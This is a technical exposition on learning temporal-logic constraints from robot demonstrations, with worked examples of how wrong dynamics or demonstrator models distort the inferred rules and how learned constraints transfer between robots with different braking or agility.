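Braking gives a tube that one can calculate by hand. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a robot moving straight towards a wall at speed $v$, with a maximum deceleration $a$. It needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop, so the tube consists of the wall and every approaching state closer than this. At 10 m/s, the tube is 10 m deep for a car that can brake at 5 m/s² and 20 m deep for one that can manage only 2.5 m/s².

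Suppose a learner watches the car with strong brakes and compares the specifications "never hit the wall" and "never enter the tube". Any trace that hits the wall has already entered the tube, and any trace that enters the tube later hits the wall. The two formulas therefore agree on every possible trace, provided no trace ends while the car is in the tube but short of the wall. By the earlier proof, both entropy models then give the formulas equal likelihood, however many stops in front of the wall the learner sees. The same is true of the other car and its tube.

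When each learned tube is transferred to the other car as a fixed set of forbidden distances and speeds, the result depends on how that car uses the set.

| Tube learned on | Moved to | Planner avoids the tube, knowing the new car's brakes | Car brakes fully only at the edge of the tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong brakes (10 m) | Weak brakes | Starts braking by 20 m and stops in time | Hits the wall at 7.1 m/s |
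| Weak brakes (20 m) | Strong brakes | Slows down from 20 m, although 10 m is enough | Stops 10 m short of the wall |

The crash happens because the 10 m boundary marks where the first car can still stop. A safety filter that allowed every state outside the learned tube would let the second car reach a point from which it cannot stop. A planner that looks far enough ahead avoids this because it predicts that the second car, with its weak brakes, will enter the forbidden region unless it starts braking at 20 m, the boundary of that car's own tube.

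That holds in general when the learned tube lies inside the new system's own tube. If the new system starts outside its own tube, it can stay outside indefinitely and so avoid the smaller learned tube. If it starts inside, it cannot guarantee avoiding the failure set, which is part of the learned tube. The states it has to avoid are therefore exactly those in its own tube. Qadri and colleagues predict excessive caution when a constraint moves from a moderately agile system to a less agile one, but they also assume the tubes are nested in this way, which rules out excessive caution.

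Moving the rule from a car with weak brakes to one with strong brakes causes excessive caution, and better planning cannot remove it because the rule forbids states that are safe for the new car. At 15 m from the wall, the car with strong brakes could safely travel at 12.2 m/s, but the moved rule limits it to 8.7 m/s. If a task starts 15 m away at 10 m/s, the car already violates the rule and no plan can satisfy it, even though the car could stop with 5 m to spare. Qadri and colleagues identify this kind of infeasibility as another limit on transfer.

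They propose recovering the failure set by collecting demonstrations under several dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. They have not tested this. For the two cars, the intersection at 10 m/s is 10 m, the same as the stronger car's tube alone, so the weaker car adds nothing. Reducing it to 1 m would require a car that can brake at 50 m/s². The proposal should work better if the systems have different strengths. If one car brakes well and another steers well, each can escape from some states that trap the other, so the intersection can be smaller than either tube.

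The choice of vocabulary can also help. If the candidate formulas can refer to "wall" but not to speed or distance, the learner cannot express the tube and has to use the failure set. Qadri and colleagues similarly suggest learning constraints over features that do not depend on the dynamics. But someone has to choose those features in advance, and the demonstrations do not show whether the choice was right.

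### Transferring a correct rule and transferring an inferred one

According to a well-known argument, constraints should transfer better than penalties. Liu and colleagues give an example with two paths. The shorter path passes through a certain state and earns 10, while the longer one avoids it and earns 9. An expert always takes the longer path. Either a constraint that forbids the state or a penalty slightly larger than 1 for entering it, say 1.5, would explain this choice.

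Now suppose that in a new environment the longer path earns only 8. With the penalty, the shorter path is worth 8.5, so the agent takes it and enters the state. With the constraint, it still takes the longer path. Liu and colleagues conclude that the constraint rules out the state whatever the new dynamics and rewards are, while the effect of the penalty depends on both.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats many constraints as part of the environment, like a speed limit that applies to every vehicle, so constraints learned from one agent can be reused for another. The paper describes transferring constraints learned from a simulated four-legged robot to a point-like robot and to a copy of the original with two legs disabled.

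This reasoning holds only if the learner has inferred the right constraint. "Never hit the wall" means the same for both cars, and a planner can work out the braking point for each. But if the first car has weak brakes, its demonstrations fit "never come within 20 m of the wall at 10 m/s" equally well, and that constraint would still apply to the new car even if its brakes were stronger. In the two-path example, the expert may have avoided the state only because her vehicle would have got stuck there. A constraint would then keep a better vehicle out for no reason, while the penalty would at least allow it to enter when the benefit was large enough.

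### Inferred logic constraints in new environments

How well inferred formulas transfer in practice is a separate question, which *ILCL* (inverse logic-constraint learning; Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) tested on simulated robots. The learner is given the reward and infers a temporal-logic constraint by alternating between two steps. A genetic algorithm combines and mutates formulas to find one that every demonstration satisfies and that the policies found so far violate as often as possible. Reinforcement learning then finds a policy that maximizes reward while obeying the formula. At the end, the learner keeps the formula whose policy acts most like the demonstrator.

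| Task | True constraint | Demonstrations | Changes in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, first version | Always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 20 | Number, size and position of the regions; a workspace 1.5 times as large; 50 steps instead of 25 |
| Navigation, second version | Visit red, green and blue in that order | 20 | As above |
| Wiping | Press on the surface between two points and avoid contact elsewhere | 100 | Surfaces with waves of various frequencies |
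| Inserting a peg in a shallow hole | Keep the peg in contact with the hole and the gripper at the right stages | 100 | Hole tilted by 45 or 90 degrees instead of at most 10; 60 steps instead of 30 |

In each new environment, the researchers trained a new policy under the inferred formula, so they were testing the formula rather than the old policy. Their method violated the true constraint least often in all four tasks. The five other methods each violated it in more than 85.9 per cent of runs on every task, except for a reward-learning method on the wiping task, where the robot often got stuck at the start.

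These results are encouraging for using logic to represent what carries over. But part of the advantage is unrelated to transfer, because three of the other methods could learn constraints only on single states and actions, and such constraints cannot express an order of events without extra memory.

The new method still violated the true constraint in 63.3 per cent of runs on the peg task. Much of this seems to come from the policy search rather than the formula. Cho and colleagues say this search softens the constraint in favour of reward. Among runs that fully satisfied an example formula for this task, 11.2 per cent violated the true constraint. The average across example formulas, one from each of the four tasks, was 7.8 per cent. With the inferred peg constraint, a real robot arm also inserted pegs into holes tilted at −25, 60 and 90 degrees, after up to four hours of training for each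 angle.

The simulated tests varied the layouts, surfaces and angles but not the strength of the robot's brakes or motors, so they did not directly test the problem with the two cars. The learner also received the features that the true constraints use, such as distances to coloured regions and contact forces. These features transfer well, but choosing them removes some of the ambiguity in advance.

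One of the inferred formulas contains an error that demonstrations could easily fail to reveal. In the first navigation task, the true constraint requires the robot to stay more than 0.2 units from red throughout, and more than 0.25 from blue until it comes within 0.08 of green. The inferred thresholds are close, at 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081, but the formula puts the rule about red inside the "until" clause, as "always avoid red, and avoid blue, until reaching green". If the robot starts away from green, it must still avoid red for the whole trace. If it starts beside green, the "until" clause is satisfied at once, and the formula allows the robot to drive into red.

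## What wrong dynamics do to the inferred formula

When two formulas agree on every possible trace, a learner with the correct dynamics can only use its prior to choose between them. If its dynamics are wrong, the learner can find strong evidence for one of them, and each further demonstration adds to that evidence. Wrong dynamics can also hide a rule that the demonstrator was following.

For formulas, these conclusions come from calculation. None of the experiments on formulas described so far varied the assumed dynamics while keeping the demonstrations fixed, although *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) studies mismatched dynamics for rewards. Most of the measurements come from a related problem, inferring forbidden states. In the calculations below, the demonstrator knows the true dynamics and only the learner assumes the wrong ones.

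### How the error grows with the data

Write $q_\varphi$ for the true random satisfaction rate of a formula and $\hat q_\varphi$ for the rate that the learner calculates from its assumed dynamics. If all $m$ demonstrations satisfy both $\varphi$ and $\psi$, the maximum-entropy model multiplies the prior odds of $\varphi$ against $\psi$ by $(\hat q_\psi/\hat q_\varphi)^m$. Taking logarithms separates the correct evidence from the error:

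$$m\ln\frac{\hat q_\psi}{\hat q_\varphi} = \underbrace{m\ln\frac{q_\psi}{q_\varphi}}_{\text{correct evidence}} + \underbrace{m\left(\ln\frac{\hat q_\psi}{q_\psi}-\ln\frac{\hat q_\varphi}{q_\varphi}\right)}_{\text{error}} .$$

The evidence and the error both scale in proportion to the number of demonstrations, so collecting more doesn't shrink the error relative to the evidence. More data would average out random mistakes, but this mistake is in the learner's model of the dynamics and recurs with every demonstration. If the learner gets both rates wrong by the same factor, however, the two errors cancel.

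Suppose that random behaviour satisfies $\varphi$ 20 per cent of the time and $\psi$ 25 per cent of the time. Each demonstration should raise the odds for $\varphi$ by a factor of 1.25, to more than 10 to 1 after 11 demonstrations. If the learner estimates the rate for $\psi$ at 19 per cent instead of 25, each demonstration raises the odds for $\psi$ by a factor of 1.05. The odds for the wrong formula are then only 1.8 to 1 after 11 demonstrations, but about 170 to 1 after 100.

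Small errors in the transition probabilities can produce large errors in a rate, because they accumulate along the trace. Suppose a robot moving at random touches red with probability $h$ at every step, so "always not red" has a rate of $(1-h)^\tau$ over $\tau$ steps. The evidence for the formula from $m$ demonstrations is then $m\tau\ln\frac{1}{1-h}$, so the effect of an error in the logarithm grows in proportion to the length of the trace. If the true $h$ is 0.02 and the learner assumes 0.03, it overstates the odds for the formula by a factor of 2.8 after ten demonstrations of ten steps, and by a factor of about 170 after ten demonstrations of 50 steps.

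Failed attempts make the score less sensitive. If the demonstrations satisfy a formula with frequency $c$, a small relative error $\epsilon$ in its rate changes the log score by about

$$-m\,\epsilon\,\frac{c-q}{1-q} .$$

The fraction is 1 when every demonstration satisfies the formula. It is 0.73 when 80 per cent do and the rate is 0.25, and it falls to zero as the demonstrator's success approaches that of random behaviour.

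The score drops abruptly to zero at that point, because Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give zero probability to any formula that the demonstrator satisfies less often than random behaviour would. Suppose that 400 of 500 demonstrations satisfy a formula that random behaviour would satisfy 70% of the time. The correct score favours the formula over having no rule by about 390,000 to 1. A learner that estimates the random rate at 81%, just above the demonstrated 80%, excludes the formula whatever its prior.

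### Pairs that wrong dynamics cannot reorder

When demonstrations satisfy both a stricter formula and a looser one, the maximum-entropy model favors the stricter one. Wrong dynamics can increase or eliminate that preference, but only a prior can make the model favor the looser formula.

In the grid experiment with 930 candidates, therefore, none of the 758 that the search skipped could have become the sole winner under the uniform prior, whatever the error in the dynamics. Wrong dynamics could have changed the order of the remaining 172, because any two of them either fit different demonstrations or are incomparable, meaning that neither formula implies the other. The two simple formulas in the wind example are also incomparable, which is why the assumed wind could reverse their order.

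*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) proves a similar result for a causal model. The demonstrator pursues a known reward, but never takes an action whose chance of entering a forbidden state exceeds a set limit. Lowering the limit removes some of her options and makes the others more probable. If the demonstrations still obey the lower limit, it therefore scores at least as well as the higher one. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia's causal model has no such guarantee, because a stricter formula leaves every action available and only makes some less attractive.

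Whether a demonstration obeys a rule about risk depends on the assumed dynamics. Suppose the rule allows at most a 25 per cent chance of entering a forbidden state, and the demonstrator makes a move whose true chance is 10 per cent. If the learner assumes the chance is 30 per cent, the move appears to break the rule, so the true rule gets a likelihood of zero. A learner that instead infers the limit from the demonstrations would keep the rule but overestimate how much risk the demonstrator accepts.

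McPherson and colleagues tested their method with a limit of 25 per cent on a grid where each move goes in a random wrong direction with probability 0.1. From 100 simulated demonstrations, the learner recovered the true constraints in five additions, but its sixth was a mistake at the edge of the area the demonstrations covered. The learner was given the correct slip probability, so the test does not show how an error in that value would affect the inferred constraints.

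### A wall that is missing from the model

Suppose that the only red tile on a map is behind a wall, so no robot can reach it, but the learner's model omits the wall. The learner compares "never touch red" with having no rule. In reality, random behaviour always satisfies both formulas. But in the learner's model a robot can reach the red tile, so the learner calculates that random behaviour satisfies "never touch red" only 60 per cent of the time.

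All ten demonstrations avoid the tile, as they must. With equal priors, the odds for the rule should be

$$\left(\frac{1}{1}\right)^{10} = 1 .$$

The learner calculates

$$\left(\frac{1}{0.6}\right)^{10} \approx 165 .$$

After twenty demonstrations, the learner whose model omits the wall has odds of about 27,000 to 1 in favor of the rule. If the prior makes the rule ten times less probable than having no rule, a learner with the correct dynamics stays at 10 to 1 against the rule however many demonstrations it sees. With the same prior, the odds for the learner that omits the wall favor the rule from the fifth demonstration onwards.

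"Never touch red" is the stricter of two nested formulas, so the guarantee about their order holds. But the guarantee doesn't help here, because it sets no limit on the stricter formula's lead, even when that lead comes entirely from a missing wall.

The mistaken rule does no harm while the wall stands, but on another map it could send a robot on a long detour around a tile it was free to cross. The original demonstrations reveal the problem only if the demonstrator bumps into the wall, because her move then fails when it should succeed under the assumed dynamics. If the model has no slipping that could explain the failure, the demonstration has zero probability under every formula.

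The opposite error is to model a wall that does not exist. If the demonstrator is deliberately avoiding red, and random behaviour would avoid it only 60 per cent of the time, ten clean demonstrations should favour the prohibition by 165 to 1. If the learner's model contains a wall that makes red unreachable, the ratio is 1 to 1. If the modelled wall has a small gap, so that random behaviour avoids red 98 per cent of the time, the ratio is 1.2 to 1. The prohibition then needs 114 demonstrations to overcome a tenfold prior penalty, instead of five. With fewer, the learner drops a real rule, and a robot that follows the inferred formula may drive over the red tile.

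Overestimating the rate can at most erase existing evidence, but underestimating it can create evidence without limit. If the learner without the wall had assumed a rate of 0.06 instead of 0.6, the same ten demonstrations would have favoured the rule by more than a trillion to one. Overestimation may still be more dangerous in practice, because a robot without a necessary rule can cause damage, while a robot with an unnecessary rule wastes time.

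### A detour and a wet bridge

The maximum-entropy score uses the dynamics only to predict random behaviour. The causal model also uses them to predict what the demonstrator would choose, so an error in the dynamics of an option she declined can change the formula inferred from her choice.

Suppose that an agent can reach its goal by a bridge or by a detour. The bridge always reaches the goal, but wets the agent with probability 0.3. The detour keeps the agent dry and passes a brown tile, but it is longer, and reaches the goal in time with probability 0.95. The learner sees five detours and compares two formulas, "goal via brown" and "goal, staying dry". It uses the one-decision rule with a rationality coefficient of 10, so the predicted probability of the detour is

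$$\pi(\text{detour}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,10\,(p_{\text{bridge}} - p_{\text{detour}})}} ,$$

where each $p$ is the chance of satisfying the formula by that route.

The bridge never satisfies "goal via brown", because it has no brown tile, and the detour satisfies it with probability 0.95. The demonstrator therefore takes the detour with probability $1/(1+e^{-9.5})$, or 0.9999, regardless of how wet the bridge is.

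Under "goal, staying dry", the true dynamics give the bridge a success probability of 0.7 and the detour 0.95. The demonstrator takes the detour with probability $1/(1+e^{-2.5})$, or 0.924. Five detours therefore favour "goal via brown" by

$$\left(\frac{0.9999}{0.924}\right)^5 \approx 1.082^5 \approx 1.5 .$$

This is nearly a tie, which is reasonable because someone who wanted to stay dry would take five detours in a row about two-thirds of the time.

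Now suppose that the learner assumes the bridge never wets anyone. The bridge then satisfies "goal, staying dry" with probability 1, which makes it slightly better than the detour. The predicted probability of the detour falls to $1/(1+e^{0.5})$, or 0.378, and the odds become

$$\left(\frac{0.9999}{0.378}\right)^5 \approx 2.65^5 \approx 130 .$$

The learner concludes that the agent went out of its way for the brown tile. The demonstrations are unchanged, and the model differs only in one number about the bridge, which no demonstration crosses. The correct and incorrect models give the same probability to every observed transition, so comparing those transitions with the model would not reveal the mistake.

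The wrong model also removes the evidence that the agent cares about staying dry. Under "goal" alone, the detour has a probability of 0.378 whether or not the bridge is wet. Five detours favour "goal, staying dry" over "goal" by 88 to 1 under the true dynamics, but they favour neither formula when the bridge is assumed to be dry.

How much an error matters depends on its direction.

| Assumed chance that the bridge wets the agent | Predicted chance of the detour under "goal, staying dry" | Odds for "goal via brown" after five detours |
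|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 130 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 11 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.3 (true) | 0.92 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.1 to 1 |

A learner that overestimates the risk by 0.2 gets the odds almost right, while one that underestimates it by 0.2 gets them wrong by a factor of seven. Overestimating matters less because once a route is clearly worse than its alternative, making it even worse hardly changes the prediction.

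More demonstrations may not correct the mistake, even if some include bridge crossings. Suppose that the demonstrator wants to stay dry and follows the choice rule with the true dynamics. She then crosses the bridge in 7.6 per cent of her runs, or once for every twelve detours. Each crossing is strong evidence against "goal via brown", because that formula makes a crossing almost impossible. If the learner assumes the correct dynamics, one crossing outweighs 88 detours, so the learner soon favours the right formula. If the learner assumes that the bridge is almost perfectly dry, one crossing outweighs only about nine detours. The demonstrator makes twelve detours per crossing, so in the long run the learner favours the wrong formula.

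The agent would get wet in three out of ten of those crossings, which is information about the bridge. But a learner that keeps its assumed dynamics fixed doesn't use this information, because the transition probabilities cancel when it compares formulas.

### One data set and two background models

*Information-Guided Temporal Logic Inference with Prior Knowledge* (Xu, Ornik and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to a direct sensitivity experiment on formulas, although it has no demonstrator. It looks for formulas that describe how a set of traces departs from prior beliefs. Its score is the same Kullback-Leibler divergence as in the maximum-entropy model, divided by the length of the trace, but with a Markov chain representing the prior beliefs in place of random actions under the assumed dynamics.

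One test used 100 simulated traces of a walker on the numbers 1 to 10. Away from the ends, the walker stepped down with probability 0.6, stepped up with probability 0.2 and otherwise stayed where it was. The test scored formulas on these traces against two different background chains.

| Background chain | Step down | Stay | Step up | Conditions in the inferred formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | All of the form "at or below" a number |
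| Second | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | All of the form "at or above" a number |

Part of the formula inferred against the first chain required the walker to keep returning to 1. The formula inferred against the second was satisfied if the walker reached 5 or more at some time between steps 16 and 99, or met one of two similar conditions. Anyone who read these formulas as aims would wrongly conclude that the walker was trying to stay low in the first case and to climb in the second.

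Both formulas correctly describe how the data differ from a given expectation, which is what Xu and colleagues set out to find, and they do not present this result as an error. But the test shows that changing the background model can reverse the content of the formula even when the data stay the same. A specification learner that uses this score has the same property. The test does not show how often realistic errors in a robot's dynamics would cause such a reversal, because the two chains differ greatly and the walker had no goal.

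### When a rough model is good enough

There is also evidence that a learner can tolerate an inaccurate dynamics model. In *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021) deliberately gave the learner a crude model of the physics and inferred which states a demonstrator whose reward was already known was avoiding.

The system was a pendulum driven by a motor at its base. The demonstrator had to bring it from one angle and speed to another in five seconds, using as little torque as possible and staying out of a forbidden region. Dividing the ranges of angle and speed into ten parts each gave 100 candidate regions. The researchers simulated the demonstrations in steps of a hundredth of a second. The learner instead used a table of 100 to 1,600 states, in which every position within a cell behaved as if it were at the centre.

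The learner's score for a region depends only on the probability $\Phi$ that a demonstrator without the constraint would enter it. Each demonstration that stays out of the region multiplies the odds for the constraint by $1/(1-\Phi)$. This score has the same form as the maximum-entropy score, except that it assumes a demonstrator who pursues the known reward instead of one who acts at random. The effect of an error in $\Phi$ therefore also grows with the number of demonstrations.

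The coarse tables were poor models of the pendulum. When the researchers planned with a table and executed the plan under the true physics, the pendulum missed its goal, and missed by more when the table had fewer cells. Yet tables of every size were about equally good at predicting which regions the demonstrator would enter, apart from a small improvement between 100 and 400 cells. With a suitable time step, the true constraint ranked among the five most probable of the 100 candidates after nine demonstrations, whatever the size of the table.

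Stocking and colleagues also tried a pendulum that could change its length, a four-dimensional system they represented with 2,500 states. After five demonstrations, the two most probable regions closely matched the true constraint, even though its edges did not line up with those of the candidates.

The demonstrator planned with the true physics and the learner did not. Several features of the test explain why this mismatch did so little harm. The learner discards any region that a demonstration enters, and it checks this on the recorded path without using the table. So a region that an unconstrained demonstrator would often enter is either forbidden or soon eliminated. The demonstrations therefore provide information about the strongest alternatives to the true constraint, whereas the five detours provided none about the bridge.

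The candidates were also similar. Stocking and colleagues recommend regions of equal size, because size alone tends to raise a region's $\Phi$. Rounding errors that affect similar regions in similar ways partly cancel, like the common factor in the equation for the log odds. A wall missing from the model, however, raises the score of one rule but not that of its rival, so the error does not cancel.

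Finally, the test was lenient because the true constraint only had to rank in the top five. Such a ranking is useful to a doctor looking for the movements that a patient with back pain avoids, which is one of the intended applications. But a robot that has to act on a single formula needs the true constraint to rank first.

Even on the simple pendulum, the method did not tolerate every error in the dynamics. With 100 cells and a time step of 0.2 seconds, the modelled pendulum usually could not leave its cell within one step, so the table recorded it as standing still. The true constraint then ranked poorly. This table was wrong about which regions the pendulum could reach, whereas the others were wrong only about the details of its motion. Stocking and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for other dynamics, and they leave open which kinds of system suit the method.

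*Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) reports another case in which inference tolerated inaccurate dynamics. The method inferred two flat boundaries that a simulated robot arm had to respect by searching for boundaries that would make the arm's path optimal. It assumed that the gripper moves exactly as far as commanded, while the simulator used more complicated physics. The inference was still effective on the paths the simulated robot actually took, even from a single demonstration.

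However, the researchers had planned those paths with the simplified model and then used a controller to keep the gripper close to the plan. The demonstrator therefore believed the same dynamics that the learner assumed, and a learner should do well when only the true dynamics differ.

Other studies of constraint inference found larger effects. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) added random noise to the movements of simulated robots. The methods generally worked until the noise reached a threshold, but moderate noise led two of them to infer stricter constraints. Because the noise was part of the environment and not an error in the learner's model, this result shows how the inferred constraints vary with the dynamics, not the effect of a wrong assumption about them. *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification*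 (2024) examined a mismatch between the training environment and the one where the robot is deployed. It found that this mismatch can "significantly compromise the reliability of the inferred constraints" and lead to unsafe movements.

Together with the calculations, these results suggest that a learner can tolerate errors in the dynamics that are small, affect all the candidates about equally, and concern only details of the motion. It may not tolerate an error about whether a state is reachable, or about the risk of an option that the demonstrator always declines. The model's overall error is a poor predictor of whether the learner will infer the right task. A table that gets the pendulum's position wrong everywhere can still lead to a good ranking of the constraints, while a model of the agent's surroundings that is wrong only about one bridge can give odds of 130 to 1 for the wrong task.

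## What a wrong model of the demonstrator does to the inferred formula

In the examples below, the learner knows the true transition probabilities but is wrong about how the demonstrator deals with chance, how reliably she chooses well, or what she believes about the environment.

### One failed attempt

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia compared their causal model with the earlier maximum-entropy model on a single failed demonstration, in which the robot is blown off course on its way to a charger. They used a horizon of 15 steps and a slip probability of 1/32, and fixed the competence at 0.9 for every formula. Under the causal model, the demonstration was more than three times as likely given the true task as given "avoid lava", "recharge" or no task (the formula "true"). The maximum-entropy model ranked the true task last.

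| Formula | Maximum-entropy score relative to no task | Odds against the formula | Random satisfaction rate this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid lava | -2.83 | 7.1 to 1 | 0.29 |
| Recharge | -3.16 | 8.9 to 1 | 0.11 |
| The true task | -3.17 | 9.0 to 1 | 0.10 |

The odds in the table treat the scores as base-2 logarithms. The paper defines them as natural logarithms, but that cannot be right at this competence, because the natural logarithm of the lowest possible likelihood ratio, 0.1, is -2.30. The base doesn't affect the ranking, but if the scores for the six demonstrations on the grid are also in base 2, the full task's lead of 12 over the runner-up means odds of about 4,000 to 1 instead of 160,000 to 1.

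The lower limit of 0.1 comes from the maximum-entropy likelihood, which multiplies a failed trace's probability under random behaviour by $(1-c_\varphi)/(1-q_\varphi)$, the demonstrator's failure rate divided by that of random behaviour. Neither rate depends on what the robot attempted in this trace. With the competence fixed, the ratio is smallest for the formula that random behaviour satisfies least often. That formula is the true task, because it implies both of its rivals, so it had to come last. The ratio is also below 1 for any task at which the demonstrator is better than random, so a failed attempt at such a task counts as evidence that she had no task. Estimating the competence from the data would not have helped, because one failure in one attempt gives a competence of zero, and the rule that a demonstrator must be at least as good as random would then have excluded all three formulas.

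The same move can be evidence for a task under the causal model and against it under the maximum-entropy model. Suppose a robot can either move towards a charger, which it reaches unless it slips with probability 1/32, or move away and never reach it. At a competence of 0.9, the causal model predicts that a robot trying to recharge moves towards the charger 93 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a robot with no task. Moving towards the charger and slipping is therefore evidence for "recharge" by 1.9 to 1, while moving away is evidence against it by 7 to 1. Under the maximum-entropy model, both are evidence against it by 5.2 to 1.

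The two models differ in how they explain a competent demonstrator's failures. The maximum-entropy model makes failing traces less likely but keeps their proportions the same as under random behaviour, which fails mostly by going the wrong way. Wrong turns therefore account for 97 per cent of the demonstrator's failures in this model, and slips for 3 per cent. In the causal model, slips account for 29 per cent.

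The published comparison used one trace, chosen to show why the causal model was needed, but the algebra applies to any failure at a fixed competence. The error is easy to miss when most demonstrations succeed, because at the rates in the table one success is 9 to 1 evidence for the true task, enough to cancel one failure.

### Trying without succeeding

The problem is worse if even the best policy nearly always fails. In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) built a two-state environment called SlimChance to study this case. The agent is in a good state or a bad one and can try or not try. Trying leads to the good state with probability 0.01 and otherwise to the bad one, while not trying always leads to the bad one. The demonstrator wanted "always good" and tried at every step of three ten-step traces, reaching the good state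 once in 30 attempts.

A plain yes-or-no test is not much use here, because every trace violates "always good". Kasenberg and Scheutz replaced it with a violation cost, the smallest discounted number of steps that one would have to skip for the rest of the trace to satisfy the formula:

$$\mathrm{Viol}_\varphi(\xi) = \min_{N:\; \xi \setminus N \,\models\, \varphi} \; \sum_{t \in N} \gamma^t .$$

Here $N$ is the set of skipped steps, $\xi \setminus N$ is the trace without them, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A trace that is good at all but one step has a low cost, and one that is never good has a high cost.

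They used this cost to compute two scores. The state-based score measures what happened. It adds up the violation costs of the states the demonstrator visited and subtracts the cost expected from random behaviour. The action-based score measures what she could have expected to happen. To compute it, the learner builds a policy that picks at random among the actions she took in a given situation, or among all actions if the situation doesn't appear in the demonstrations. The learner then uses the dynamics to calculate the policy's expected violation cost and again subtracts the cost of random behaviour.

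The researchers ran a genetic algorithm 20 times with each score to search for formulas that scored well and had few symbols. They kept the formulas that no other formula in the same run beat on both counts. "Always good" was among them in all 20 runs with the action-based score, but in only two with the state-based score. The other 18 state-based runs returned "always false", which no trace can satisfy but which had the same score as "always good".

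The actions contain far more evidence than the states. Someone acting at random has about a one-in-a-billion chance of trying 30 times out of 30. One good state in 30 steps is only 1.7 times as likely for someone who always tries as for someone who acts at random.

However, the search kept "always good" because it was the simplest formula, even though it did not have the best action-based score. In five runs the search also found "always, good now or at the next step", whose score was about twice as good. Kasenberg and Scheutz leave open how to choose between a simple formula and one that explains the behaviour better.

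In their other test, a deterministic world with a vacuum-cleaning robot, both scores returned the same two formulas in every run, "always, the room is clean" and "always eventually, the room is clean". Neither was the formula the researchers had given the demonstrator, but both were simpler and led to the same behaviour. The world had only 77 states, but the action-based runs took about nine hours on average.

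The action-based score also requires a correct model of the dynamics. If the learner believed that trying never works, trying and not trying would have the same expected cost, and the 30 attempts would provide no evidence about the formula. Kasenberg and Scheutz assume known transition probabilities and leave unknown ones to future work.

The causal model, which also scores actions, can also give the evidence too little weight if its rationality coefficient is too low. When each step is treated as a separate decision with the aim "good at the next step", trying raises the chance of success by only 0.01. At a coefficient of 10, the model therefore predicts that the demonstrator tries 52.5 per cent of the time, and thirty attempts in a row favour this aim over having none by only 4.3 to 1. At a coefficient of 500, the ratio is nearly 900 million to 1. The coefficient cannot be fitted to her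 success rate, because one success in 30 is more than even the best policy would achieve on average.

### Assuming too little competence, or too much

The bridge and the detour show how the coefficient can change which formula wins. With the correct dynamics, where the bridge wets the agent with probability 0.3, five detours favoured the spurious rule "goal via brown" over the true aim, "goal, staying dry", by only 1.5 to 1. That calculation assumed a coefficient of 10. At a coefficient of 2, the predicted probability of a detour is

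$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\times 0.95}} = 0.870 \quad\text{under ``goal via brown''}, \qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\times 0.25}} = 0.622 \quad\text{under ``goal, staying dry''} ,$$

and the odds for the spurious rule rise to $(0.870/0.622)^5$, or about 5.3 to 1. A learner that expects frequent mistakes thinks that someone trying to stay dry would often take the bridge anyway, because the bridge is only somewhat worse. Five detours without a lapse then look like a coincidence, unless she had a stronger reason to avoid the bridge. The brown tile provides one, because the bridge can never satisfy that rule.

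Five detours are weak evidence either way. The last column of the table below is for 13 runs in which the demonstrator takes twelve detours and crosses the bridge once, which is typical for a true coefficient of 10.

| Coefficient the learner assumes | After five detours | After twelve detours and one crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 to 1 for "via brown" | 13 to 1 for "via brown" |
| 2 | 5.3 to 1 for "via brown" | 19 to 1 for "via brown" |
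| 5 | 3.4 to 1 for "via brown" | 1.4 to 1 for "staying dry" |
| 10 (true) | 1.5 to 1 for "via brown" | 390 to 1 for "staying dry" |
| 20 | Nearly even | 1.1 million to 1 for "staying dry" |

If the learner assumes a coefficient below about 4.8, more data of this kind makes it more confident in the wrong formula. It treats the single crossing as an ordinary lapse, when it should treat it as decisive evidence.

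Overestimating competence causes a different error, so a high coefficient is not the safe choice that the table might suggest. Suppose the demonstrator's true coefficient is 2. She still wants to stay dry, but in eight runs she typically takes five detours and crosses the bridge three times. At the correct coefficient, these runs favour "goal, staying dry" over "goal" alone by 1.4 to 1. A learner that assumes a coefficient of 10 instead favours "goal" alone by 6.3 to 1, because someone that competent would be unlikely to cross three times if she wanted to stay dry. The learner takes her mistakes as evidence that she doesn't mind getting wet, and drops a rule she was trying to follow.

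In the maximum-entropy model, the assumed competence matters less often. If the learner assumes the same competence $c$ for two formulas, it cancels from their odds for every demonstration that satisfies both or violates both. A demonstration that satisfies only one contributes a factor of $c/(1-c)$ in that formula's favor. Lowering the assumed competence from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces this factor from 9 to 4. With three such demonstrations favoring the same formula, that reduces the odds in its favor by a factor of about 11.

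Some evidence suggests that the coefficient need not be chosen precisely. In their experiments with Demonstration Informed Specification Search, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues fixed it at 10, and they report nearly identical results when they instead set it to bring the competence as close as possible to 4/5. In the detour example too, 10 and 20 lead to the same formula. But Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues compared only two reasonable settings, on one or two demonstrations, and did not try a coefficient as low as 2 or look for the point at which the result changes.

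### A limit on cost instead of a probability

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, do not use the coefficient. Their demonstrator satisfies the formula while trying to keep a cost low, such as path length. The learner assumes that the demonstrator's cost is at most $1+\delta$ times the lowest possible, for a known $\delta$.

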